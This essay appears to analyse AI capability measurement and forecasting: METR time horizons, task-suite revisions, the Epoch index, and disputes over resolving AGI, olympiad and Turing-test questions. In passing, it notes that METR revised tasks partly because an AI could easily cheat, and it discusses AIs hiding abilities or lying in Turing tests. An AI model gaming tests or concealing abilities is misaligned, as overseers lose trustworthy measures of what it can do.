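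On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours, about half the 30-hour length of its longest tasks, were unreliable. A result above that limit is best read as a lower bound. METR had released version 1.1 of its task suite 99 days earlier, partly to raise the ceiling on what it could measure.

Mythos Preview was still the last point on the chart in October, when Nguyen and Fithian published their reanalysis. METR had not measured some newer systems listed on its page, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The ceiling may not be the only reason why they were not measured, because METR says it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases.

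### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR usually times four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task and nearly $1 million for 30 tasks. Recruiting the programmers is probably harder than funding them, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend a month on a test.

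Lee suggests adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, then longer ones, and expects this to keep the suite useful for at least a couple more years. That looks optimistic. Extending the longest task from 30 to 160 hours covers 2.4 doublings, which would take 17 months at the original study's rate of one every seven months, but less than nine months at the November 2026 rate of one every 3.6 months. A person working full time would need a month of that to complete the 160-hour task once.

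METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks much longer than those in the original suite, which let METR report results well past the old 16-hour limit. Newsroom America describes the times people need for the new tasks as estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The exponential trend had continued.

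The update also included open-ended tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. When the AI systems designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal notes that OpenAI found a similar weakness on judgment-heavy work in its own data. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

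These results are useful evidence of present weaknesses, but they don't yet provide a trend. If no system produces a useful design, the test is at the flat bottom of its S-curve, where it measures the rate of improvement as poorly as a saturated test does at the top. A forecaster could not tell from these results whether useful designs were six months or ten years away.

Judgment tasks are also harder to score. Software can check whether a program runs, but a person has to decide whether a research idea is good, and experts may disagree. Lee points out that employers have the same difficulty judging workers on long, loosely defined projects. He expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about. For someone forecasting automated AI research, this gap is a worse problem than ordinary saturation, because the remaining obstacles may be in the work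 that is hardest to measure.

### What a new version does to old estimates

When METR changes its tasks, it also changes the scale, so horizons from different versions are not automatically comparable. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an AI could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made estimates for strong systems more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

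METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems on the new version. The table gives six of the results.

| AI system | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

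The estimates for the weak systems fell and those for the strong ones rose, so the trend became steeper. From the first GPT-4 in the table to GPT-5, the horizon grows 26-fold in version 1.0 and 61-fold in version 1.1. Most of the new estimates are within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, as its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

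METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also replaced the software that runs the tests. When METR ran the old tasks on both the old and new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributed only a small part of the overall change to the software, and most of it to the tasks and random variation between runs.

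Costa examined how the two versions relate in an audit with data up to August 2026. It fitted a straight line to seven systems measured on both, using the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* log₂(old horizon)

If *b* were 1, the revision would multiply every horizon by the same number, so forecasters could easily convert old results and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa found a slope *b* of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), which means a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR calculated. Most of the apparent speedup between the two published trends thus comes from the change of version, not from faster progress in AI.

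The slope is uncertain. Omitting any one of the seven systems gives values between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa estimates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only departures from 1 of at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors in them would tend to make the estimated slope too low.

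The long-run trend seems unaffected, with a doubling time of 196 days in both versions, but the versions agree partly because they share their earliest points. METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it added their old estimates to the new series, which therefore combines measurements from two scales.

Costa proposes running the same group of systems, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, on every version of a benchmark. Open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, suit this purpose because researchers can still run them after a company withdraws its commercial models. However, Costa's record contains no METR horizons for its 35 open-weight systems. METR measured some, such as DeepSeek-R1, in 2025, but its comparison of the two versions lists horizons only for commercial systems.

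Revisions to this suite matter more because METR produced most of the quantitative results in Costa's audit. The record draws on at least 16 sources, but Costa calculates that it is only as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources.

When a replacement benchmark is very different from the old one, even the form of the relationship between their scores is unclear. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. After a logit transformation, which stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.976, so the new test looked like the old one with a constant amount of difficulty added. The slope was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. The choice of transformation determines whether gains on the old test carry over one for one. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so no transformation can make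 the two tests measure exactly the same thing.

### How a capability index joins benchmarks

The other repair is to combine many short-lived benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method resembles item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for estimating test takers' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. It treats whole benchmarks as the questions and predicts each score with the S-curve formula given above.

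Benchmarks can share a scale because some systems have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an AI scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and both have a slope of 1. Solving the formula for *C* − *D* gives 2.2 for the easy benchmark and −1.4 for the hard one, so their difficulties are 3.6 units apart. If a later system scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts a score of 97% on the easy one without anyone running that test. An early system tested only on the easy benchmark can go on the same scale, and a chain of overlapping benchmarks can connect systems that have no test in common.

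The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible system-benchmark pairs. It excluded systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they provided too little overlap.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. The predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Assigning set values to WinoGrande removes this ambiguity. The published index uses the same approach but rescales the numbers. A benchmark that the best systems have saturated can therefore still be useful, because its old results help to fix the positions of early systems and easy tests.

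The index gives much better continuity than a single benchmark, but it still depends on having some tests that the best systems have not saturated. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data come from the flat bottom of the curve. According to the paper, their estimated difficulty is therefore probably too high. Because the procedure estimates everything together, new results can always change the scores of old systems.

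### Reading an index in hours

The main drawback of the Epoch index is that its numbers have no meaning on their own. A reader can't infer what GPT-5 can do from its capability of 2.65. METR's method also belongs to item response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, but it ties capability to human working time. The Epoch index has no such external measure, which is why it can include tests of many different kinds. Readers can interpret its numbers by comparing them with a familiar gap, such as the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The trend of 0.55 units a year is about half that gap.

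Another way is to convert the index into a time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted this relation to METR's original data, with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The formula gives about 181 minutes for GPT-5, between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214. It gives only 43 minutes for Claude Opus 4, while METR measured 86 and 101.

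The second result probably reflects specialization. The index describes an AI's capability with a single number, but in the paper, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. Google's Gemini models did the opposite. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so an index that averages over many fields can understate a Claude model's horizon. Averaging can also hide rapid progress in one dangerous field when progress elsewhere is slower.

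The conversion also changes the apparent shape of progress. The index has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, yet under the formula both describe the same trend. The two curves illustrate the unequal units that Lewis warns about, and neither curve's shape shows whether progress is steady or accelerating.

Small errors in an index score become large errors when the score is converted to a horizon in hours. The paper's ten best systems were within about 0.2 units of each other, and a difference of that size more than doubles the converted horizon. The formula is also based on horizons of a few hours at most, so using it for a horizon of weeks assumes that the relation continues far beyond the data. Forecasters have nevertheless extended METR's trend in this way. The horizons that Naam found to be 33 and 41 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google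 were converted from index scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from a difference between METR's tasks and real work.

Even a correct index score leaves out much of what an employer would want to know. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

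## Why have questions about AI progress been hard to resolve?

A milestone question can outlast any benchmark, but somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and with AI this has often been hard even when people roughly agreed about what the systems could do. Question writers have relied on a contest that later closed, did not specify who would grade an answer, and cited a company policy that the company then rewrote. A date on a forecasting platform is an estimate of when AI will meet a question's written criteria, which may be long before or after the danger a reader has in mind.

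### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

About 1,800 people have made forecasts on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). AGI has no agreed test, so the question's author chose four tasks as a stand-in and described them as easy for "a typical college-educated human". The table gives the decisive conditions, as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). By February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The last column shows which system he credited with each.

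| Task | Decisive condition | System credited |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | At least 90%, on a set where humans also score 90% | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | All 24 rooms of the Atari game, after less than 100 hours of play | None |

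In a Turing test, judges hold text conversations with people and machines and try to tell them apart. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too small", "it" means the box.

A single "unified" system has to do all four tasks, so a bundle of separate programs does not count. The system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Mollick credited three different systems with one task each, which would not settle the question even if nobody disputed those claims. A recent system could probably repeat the older results, but someone would have to demonstrate that it can.

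The joint requirement also has a mathematical consequence. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which any AI first does each task, the resolution date *T* satisfies

*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

One neglected task can therefore keep the whole question from resolving. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has little commercial value, so a company may never run its best system on it under the required conditions. A trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, bet NO on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the Atari game and the word "unified".

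The credits are open to dispute. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4 should score only about 83% on WinoGrande, the schema set that the question names as an example. The much weaker GPT-3 is unlikely to have reached 90% on it, though it may have done so on an easier set. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem, because companies rarely publish their training data and a system trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten. A strict judge could therefore reject almost any modern system, regardless of its mathematical ability. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, yet Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* was still unresolved in December 2024.

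Questions about the Turing test have been the hardest to resolve. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the format from the 2018 contest. Each of four judges questioned one bot and one human at a time for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organizers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. Two years later, a Metaculus user nevertheless opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which resolved as ambiguous.

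The weakly general AI question could still be resolved after the Loebner Prize ended because its author asked only for a test of that type. But someone must now decide whether a given test is similar enough. GPT-4.5's credit probably rests on experiments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Participants chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when a prompt gave it a character to play, but only 36% of the time without that prompt. A replication lasted 15 minutes, still short of the Loebner Prize's 25. The judges were students and paid online participants, not experts.

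The question's author also required a system to pass "reliably" but didn't define the word. An AI that imitated people perfectly would still fail the silver-medal test almost a third of the time. Each of the four judges would have an even chance of mistaking it for the human, so the chance of it fooling at least two of them would be 11/16, or 69%.

An AI can also fail a Turing test by answering better than a person would. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that giving the exact population of Norway would not sound human. Developers therefore have to deliberately hide some of an AI's abilities for it to pass, and companies have little reason to do this for commercial products.

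A system could also meet the criteria while falling short of what the author intended. A developer could train one system on exactly these four tasks, and it would count as "unified" even if it were poor at everything else. The tasks are also short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace an office worker, let alone an AI researcher.

### What happened to the forecasts

When The Decoder reported on the question, 747 people had made forecasts and the median was January 2026, compared with October 2042 a year earlier. The question was still open after January 2026, although by Mollick's count AI had done three of the four tasks.

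In October 2025, the question's median forecast was October 17, 2027. A 2026 Metaculus listing shows the question still open, with a median only six weeks earlier, September 3, 2027, and half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. Over the same period, the median for a much harder question about "general AI" moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 8, 2030. This contrast fits the idea that the easier question now depends less on AI progress than on whether anyone will run the right tests, although a date that is already close also has less room to move earlier.

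Developers can also settle the weakly general AI question by a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the criteria. If anyone contests the claim, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on it. OpenAI came close to such a statement in September 2026 but did not make one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the new model qualified. He did not say whether GPT-6 Astra meets the question's criteria, such as exploring 24 rooms of an Atari game.

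Dropping the concrete tasks would not help much. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* defined AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. This is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it gives a judge nothing to check. A statement like Brockman's could therefore have started an argument with no agreed way to settle it.

### Matthew Barnett's stricter questions

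Matthew Barnett wrote the harder question, about the first "general AI" system, as an attempt at a better definition. Its criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, begin with a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favor the humans. The four tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", which sets a higher bar for the system than requiring tasks that a typical graduate finds easy.

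*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* notes that one of these questions requires a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model car. This requirement prevents a text-only system from qualifying, but it also makes the question less relevant to the dangers that concern most safety researchers. An AI that could run a research laboratory through a keyboard would not qualify until it could also assemble the car.

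In 2022 Barnett wrote a separate Metaculus question about the Turing test alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants have expert knowledge of AI and its weaknesses, and "adversarial" means that they are all genuinely trying to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

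Under this pass mark, the AI needs to seem more human than at least one of the five human participants. A perfect imitator would manage this with any given judge five times out of six. If four judges decided independently, it would fail by chance less than 2% of the time, compared with 31% under the Loebner rule.

Barnett's wording still requires Metaculus administrators to judge whether a published test was well designed and to exclude any that involved cheating or conflicts of interest. Someone must also recruit a group of experts for two hours or more. In October 2025 the question was open, with a median forecast of May 10, 2029.

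### Olympiad gold medals after July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) looks like a much better subject, since it takes place every year with new problems and established marking rules. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had a well-known disagreement about it. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that in February 2022 Christiano gave a less than 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

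Yudkowsky and Christiano started from the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI, which required developers to release the system as open source before the olympiad's first day. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and based his estimate on whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano kept the condition that developers must have built the AI before the olympiad. The wording of the goal also mattered, because a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving that problem.

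In early 2025 the traders began to argue about what would count. OpenAI's new models could perhaps solve the 2024 problems, and one trader thought this should settle the bet as long as the models had never seen those problems. Another replied that the models had not existed before the 2024 olympiad. The dispute ended when Christiano wrote that only the 2025 olympiad should now count. He later explained on Manifold that the probability should have been far higher under a rule allowing any past olympiad at any time. The 8% forecast could therefore look badly wrong or quite reasonable, depending on a condition that the original exchange had left partly open.

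Another trader asked on Manifold who would grade the answers. The market had no rule for this. It would resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and Yudkowsky expected the two of them to work it out.

The result came in July 2025. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had given an experimental model the new problems under the same conditions as the contestants. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the scores. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points.

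OpenAI's score was the lowest that earned gold at the olympiad, according to Scientific American, which reports that Google DeepMind's system got the same score. If the graders had deducted one point for a gap in a proof, OpenAI's result would have been silver, so it mattered a lot who the graders were, and OpenAI did not use the olympiad's official markers. But OpenAI posted the proofs online, where any mathematician could check them, and this did more for the result's credibility than the choice of graders.

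OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts. Both results appear to satisfy Christiano's wording. They did not satisfy every question about an AI winning gold:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some outsiders could use the AI before the contest. It resolved NO on July 29.
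- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in August, with an estimate of August 15, 2026.
- Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed formal proofs, which a computer can check, but set a deadline of one month for reliable publications to report the result.

All of these conditions are irrelevant to a forecaster interested in mathematical ability, but the open-source release condition may be the most important one to someone worried about misuse, because it concerns who can use the ability and whether a company can withdraw it.

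How a question resolves can depend on whether an AI's results on past contests' problems count. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal*, qumeric (2022) asked about the International Olympiad in Informatics, and Metaculus resolved the question as February 3, 2025. The contest takes place in summer or early autumn, so the resolution probably rests on an AI's performance on an earlier year's problems. Christiano ruled out that kind of evidence for the mathematics bet.

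People usually object to testing an AI on past problems because it may have seen the questions or their answers in training. A comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* therefore gives a probability for an AI that has not trained on any earlier contest questions. This condition would exclude nearly every serious entrant, and human contestants also practice on old problems. Requiring that the AI exist before the new problems are written is much easier to verify and addresses most of the concern.

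### Turing-test wagers

The longest-running dispute of this kind is a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice.

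When they set the rules of their bet, Kurzweil and Kapor foresaw many of the problems that later troubled Metaculus. A committee of three sets the detailed procedure. Each side fills one seat, and those two members choose the third. In every trial, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. The judges then rank all four candidates by how human they seem. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. The bettors can change a rule that proves unfair or infeasible, and the committee can do so if either bettor is unavailable.

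Under the rules, a session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer must pass. The committee will have to decide, and requiring one success in three would be a much lower standard than requiring three in three.

Outside claims that a chatbot has passed the Turing test can't settle Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* specifies that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation will count. In 2014, newspapers reported that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed after fooling about 30% of its judges in five-minute conversations, and the Daily Dot explained at the time why Kapor owed nothing. GPT-4.5's 73% is a far stronger result, but most of those conversations also lasted five minutes.

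The test has an institution behind it and its rules provide for a final session in 2029, so it avoids the problem that ended the Loebner questions. But there may still be no suitable contestant. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The same trader thought that one side might concede without a test, either Kurzweil for this reason or Kapor because he was convinced that AI was clever enough.

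A forecast on the bet therefore combines two probabilities:

P(Kurzweil wins) ≈ P(AI could pass) × P(a suitable AI takes the test and the committee accepts the result, if AI could pass)

If a forecaster is 95% sure that AI will have the ability by 2029 but only 65% sure that the question's other conditions will be met, their overall forecast is 62%. Someone who sees only the 62% might think the forecaster doubts the technology. In October 2025 the Metaculus version, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett 2020), was at 85%, while the Manifold market has stood at 60%. Readers can't tell from these figures alone whether the two groups disagreed about AI or about how companies and committees would behave.

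### A risk level that OpenAI stopped reporting

Some questions depend on a company's assessment of its own models. The AI Digest, a publisher of explanations and surveys about AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Four of its questions were based on OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated the danger of its models in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. One was whether the rating for persuasion would rise from medium to high.

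The median forecast was 40%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the organizers had to leave the question unresolved. The removal ended the ratings the question depended on, without changing how persuasive OpenAI's models were. The other three ratings, for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, all rose as the questions described.

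Even those answers partly reflect OpenAI's conduct. Some forecasters expected the company to be reluctant to report higher risks, which is a reason to lower a forecast even if one's view of the models stays the same.

The criterion for a high biological and chemical rating could also be met in either of two ways. OpenAI could give the rating to a model that enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or to one that meaningfully helped a person with basic training to create a known one. The question therefore resolves when the first of these conditions is met, whereas the weakly general AI question resolves only when the last of its conditions is met. Epoch AI found that many forecasters doubted that models could develop truly new threats. They seem to have been right, but GPT-5.2 appears to have met the other condition.

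### When small changes of wording move the forecast

Wording can distort a forecast before anyone tries to resolve it. The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 69 years earlier than the median date for machines that could do the same for every occupation.

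An occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing every occupation, so the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first or earlier. Some respondents may have been thinking of laws, customer preferences or the time firms take to adopt new technology. But the survey was about what machines could do, not what employers would choose, so these factors do not justify such a large gap.

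Metaculus's two questions about general AI differ far more in substance than the survey's questions do, since one requires playing an Atari game and the other requires a robot, yet their 2026 medians are only about three years apart. Metaculus forecasters can see both questions on the same site and revise their answers for years, which probably helps them stay consistent. Many survey respondents may have been answering such a question for the first time.

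Survey medians for distant milestones are therefore a poor basis for planning. Someone who needs a date for automated research could cite either figure and say the same group of experts supports it.

### Questions about metrics fail too

Epoch AI's review found problems with at least four of the AI Digest survey's five questions about benchmark scores, even though resolving such a question should only require looking up a score.

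OSWorld tests whether an AI can carry out simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was a score of 60%. The organizers first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The benchmark's tasks also changed. A July update altered most of them, the maintainers have since rewritten 10% of the instructions, and another 10% of tasks rely on live web pages. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score therefore come from different versions of the test.

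Results were incomplete for RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a recorded score of 1.13, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, but this covered only five of the seven tasks. If the model had averaged 0.8 on the other two, its full score would have been 1.04, and if it had averaged 1.5, 1.24. The median forecast of 1.1 lies between those values, so it could have been slightly too high or clearly too low. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher.

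Some of the starting values were out of date. The survey at first listed 55.0% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, although OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7%. The organizers updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened, when some forecasters had already based their reasoning on the old one.

The survey gave the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-year value at about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the survey's figure and $19.2 billion from Epoch AI's. Both are far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error.

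The starting and final scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came from different evaluators. The starting score was about 24%, from OpenAI's internal tests of o3, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was 18.7%. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 percentage points using OpenAI's starting score, or 22 using Epoch AI's.

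The conditions of a test can matter even more than who runs it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. A question about whether an AI would exceed 90% could resolve either way unless it specified the software.

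### Types of fault

These cases fall into six types, all of which affect both milestone questions and metrics.

| Fault | In a milestone question | In a metric question |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria differ from what people care about | "General AI" requires assembling a model car | RE-Bench's tidy tasks stand in for real AI research |
| The test ends or changes | The Loebner Prize closed, and OpenAI dropped persuasion | OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks |
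| Nobody runs the test | Companies have little reason to play Montezuma's Revenge | Nobody ran the strongest models on RE-Bench |
| The conditions are incomplete | Traders disagreed about past olympiad problems | GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software |
| The record is wrong or out of date | Newspapers reported a Turing-test pass in 2014 | The survey used an old revenue figure |
| The wording shifts the answers | "Every task" and "every occupation" gave dates 69 years apart | Annualized revenue is easy to confuse with a full year's total |

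A fault in a milestone question can reverse the answer or leave the question without one, as happened with the persuasion question when OpenAI changed its policy. Faults in metric questions usually shift a number by an amount that someone can estimate afterwards, but they are easier to miss. It was obvious that the persuasion question had failed, whereas the 66.3% result looked sound until someone corrected it.

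Closed contests, tests that nobody runs and long lists of conditions that must all be met tend to make a milestone question resolve later than the ability appears, or never. The 2026 status of the weakly general AI question is therefore poor evidence that AI lacked the abilities the question's author had in mind. Late resolution is the dangerous kind of error for a warning system, because a company or government that waits for a formal resolution may still be waiting after the ability has arrived.

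## How well have extrapolated trends predicted later results?

Each new measurement of a trend metric tests earlier extrapolations, whereas a question about an event can stay unresolved for years. The test is fair only if the measurement came after the forecast, because anyone can fit a smooth curve to points they have already seen. Most published extrapolations of AI capability since 2024 have been too low when tested this way. Forecasters correctly expected steady growth but usually underestimated the rate.

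### METR's trend after March 2025

When Kwa and colleagues published their study in March 2025, the leading system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The long-run doubling time was seven months. The few systems from 2024 suggested a shorter doubling time, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts at about four months. The table extends both trends from 60 minutes to the release dates of later systems and compares the projections with METR's measurements, all in minutes.

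| System | Projected, 7-month doubling | Projected, 4-month doubling | Measured (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 71 | 80 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 102 | 153 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 146 | 284 | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 185 | 430 | about 720 (318–3,960) |

The seven-month projection is always below METR's interval, while the four-month projection is always inside it but below the central estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimate is 12 hours, compared with about 3 hours under the seven-month projection and 7 hours under the four-month projection. That estimate implies a doubling every 3.2 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the ends of its interval imply doubling times of about two and five months.

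These four tests are not independent, because the projections share a starting point and the systems attempted mostly the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a seven-month trend starting at 106 minutes would pass through all four later intervals. However, an error that large in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate would probably have affected the later systems' estimates too.

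How well each trend fits also depends on the version of the task suite. The measurements above use the version that METR released in January 2026. On the original suite, the seven-month trend predicts 95 minutes for GPT-5 and 136 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the four-month trend predicts 142 and 265. METR measured 138 and 289, much closer to the four-month predictions. But the intervals around those measurements were wide enough to include the seven-month predictions too, so METR could still describe its 2025 measurements as consistent with the historical trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later conference version of the original study, added o3 but kept the seven-month figure and said only that the trend may have accelerated since 2024.

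### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median slightly higher because growth might have sped up.

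The forecast looked too low within weeks. On March 5, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the median to over 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the task suite was nearly saturated, and she relied more on results from individual tasks. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's data that take people more than eight hours, the system had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

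The January median implies a doubling time of 5.8 months. At that rate, the new starting point of 12 hours would grow to about 44 hours by the end of the year, so the higher starting point explains less than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from a faster rate, since growing from 12 hours to 100 requires doubling every 3.5 months.

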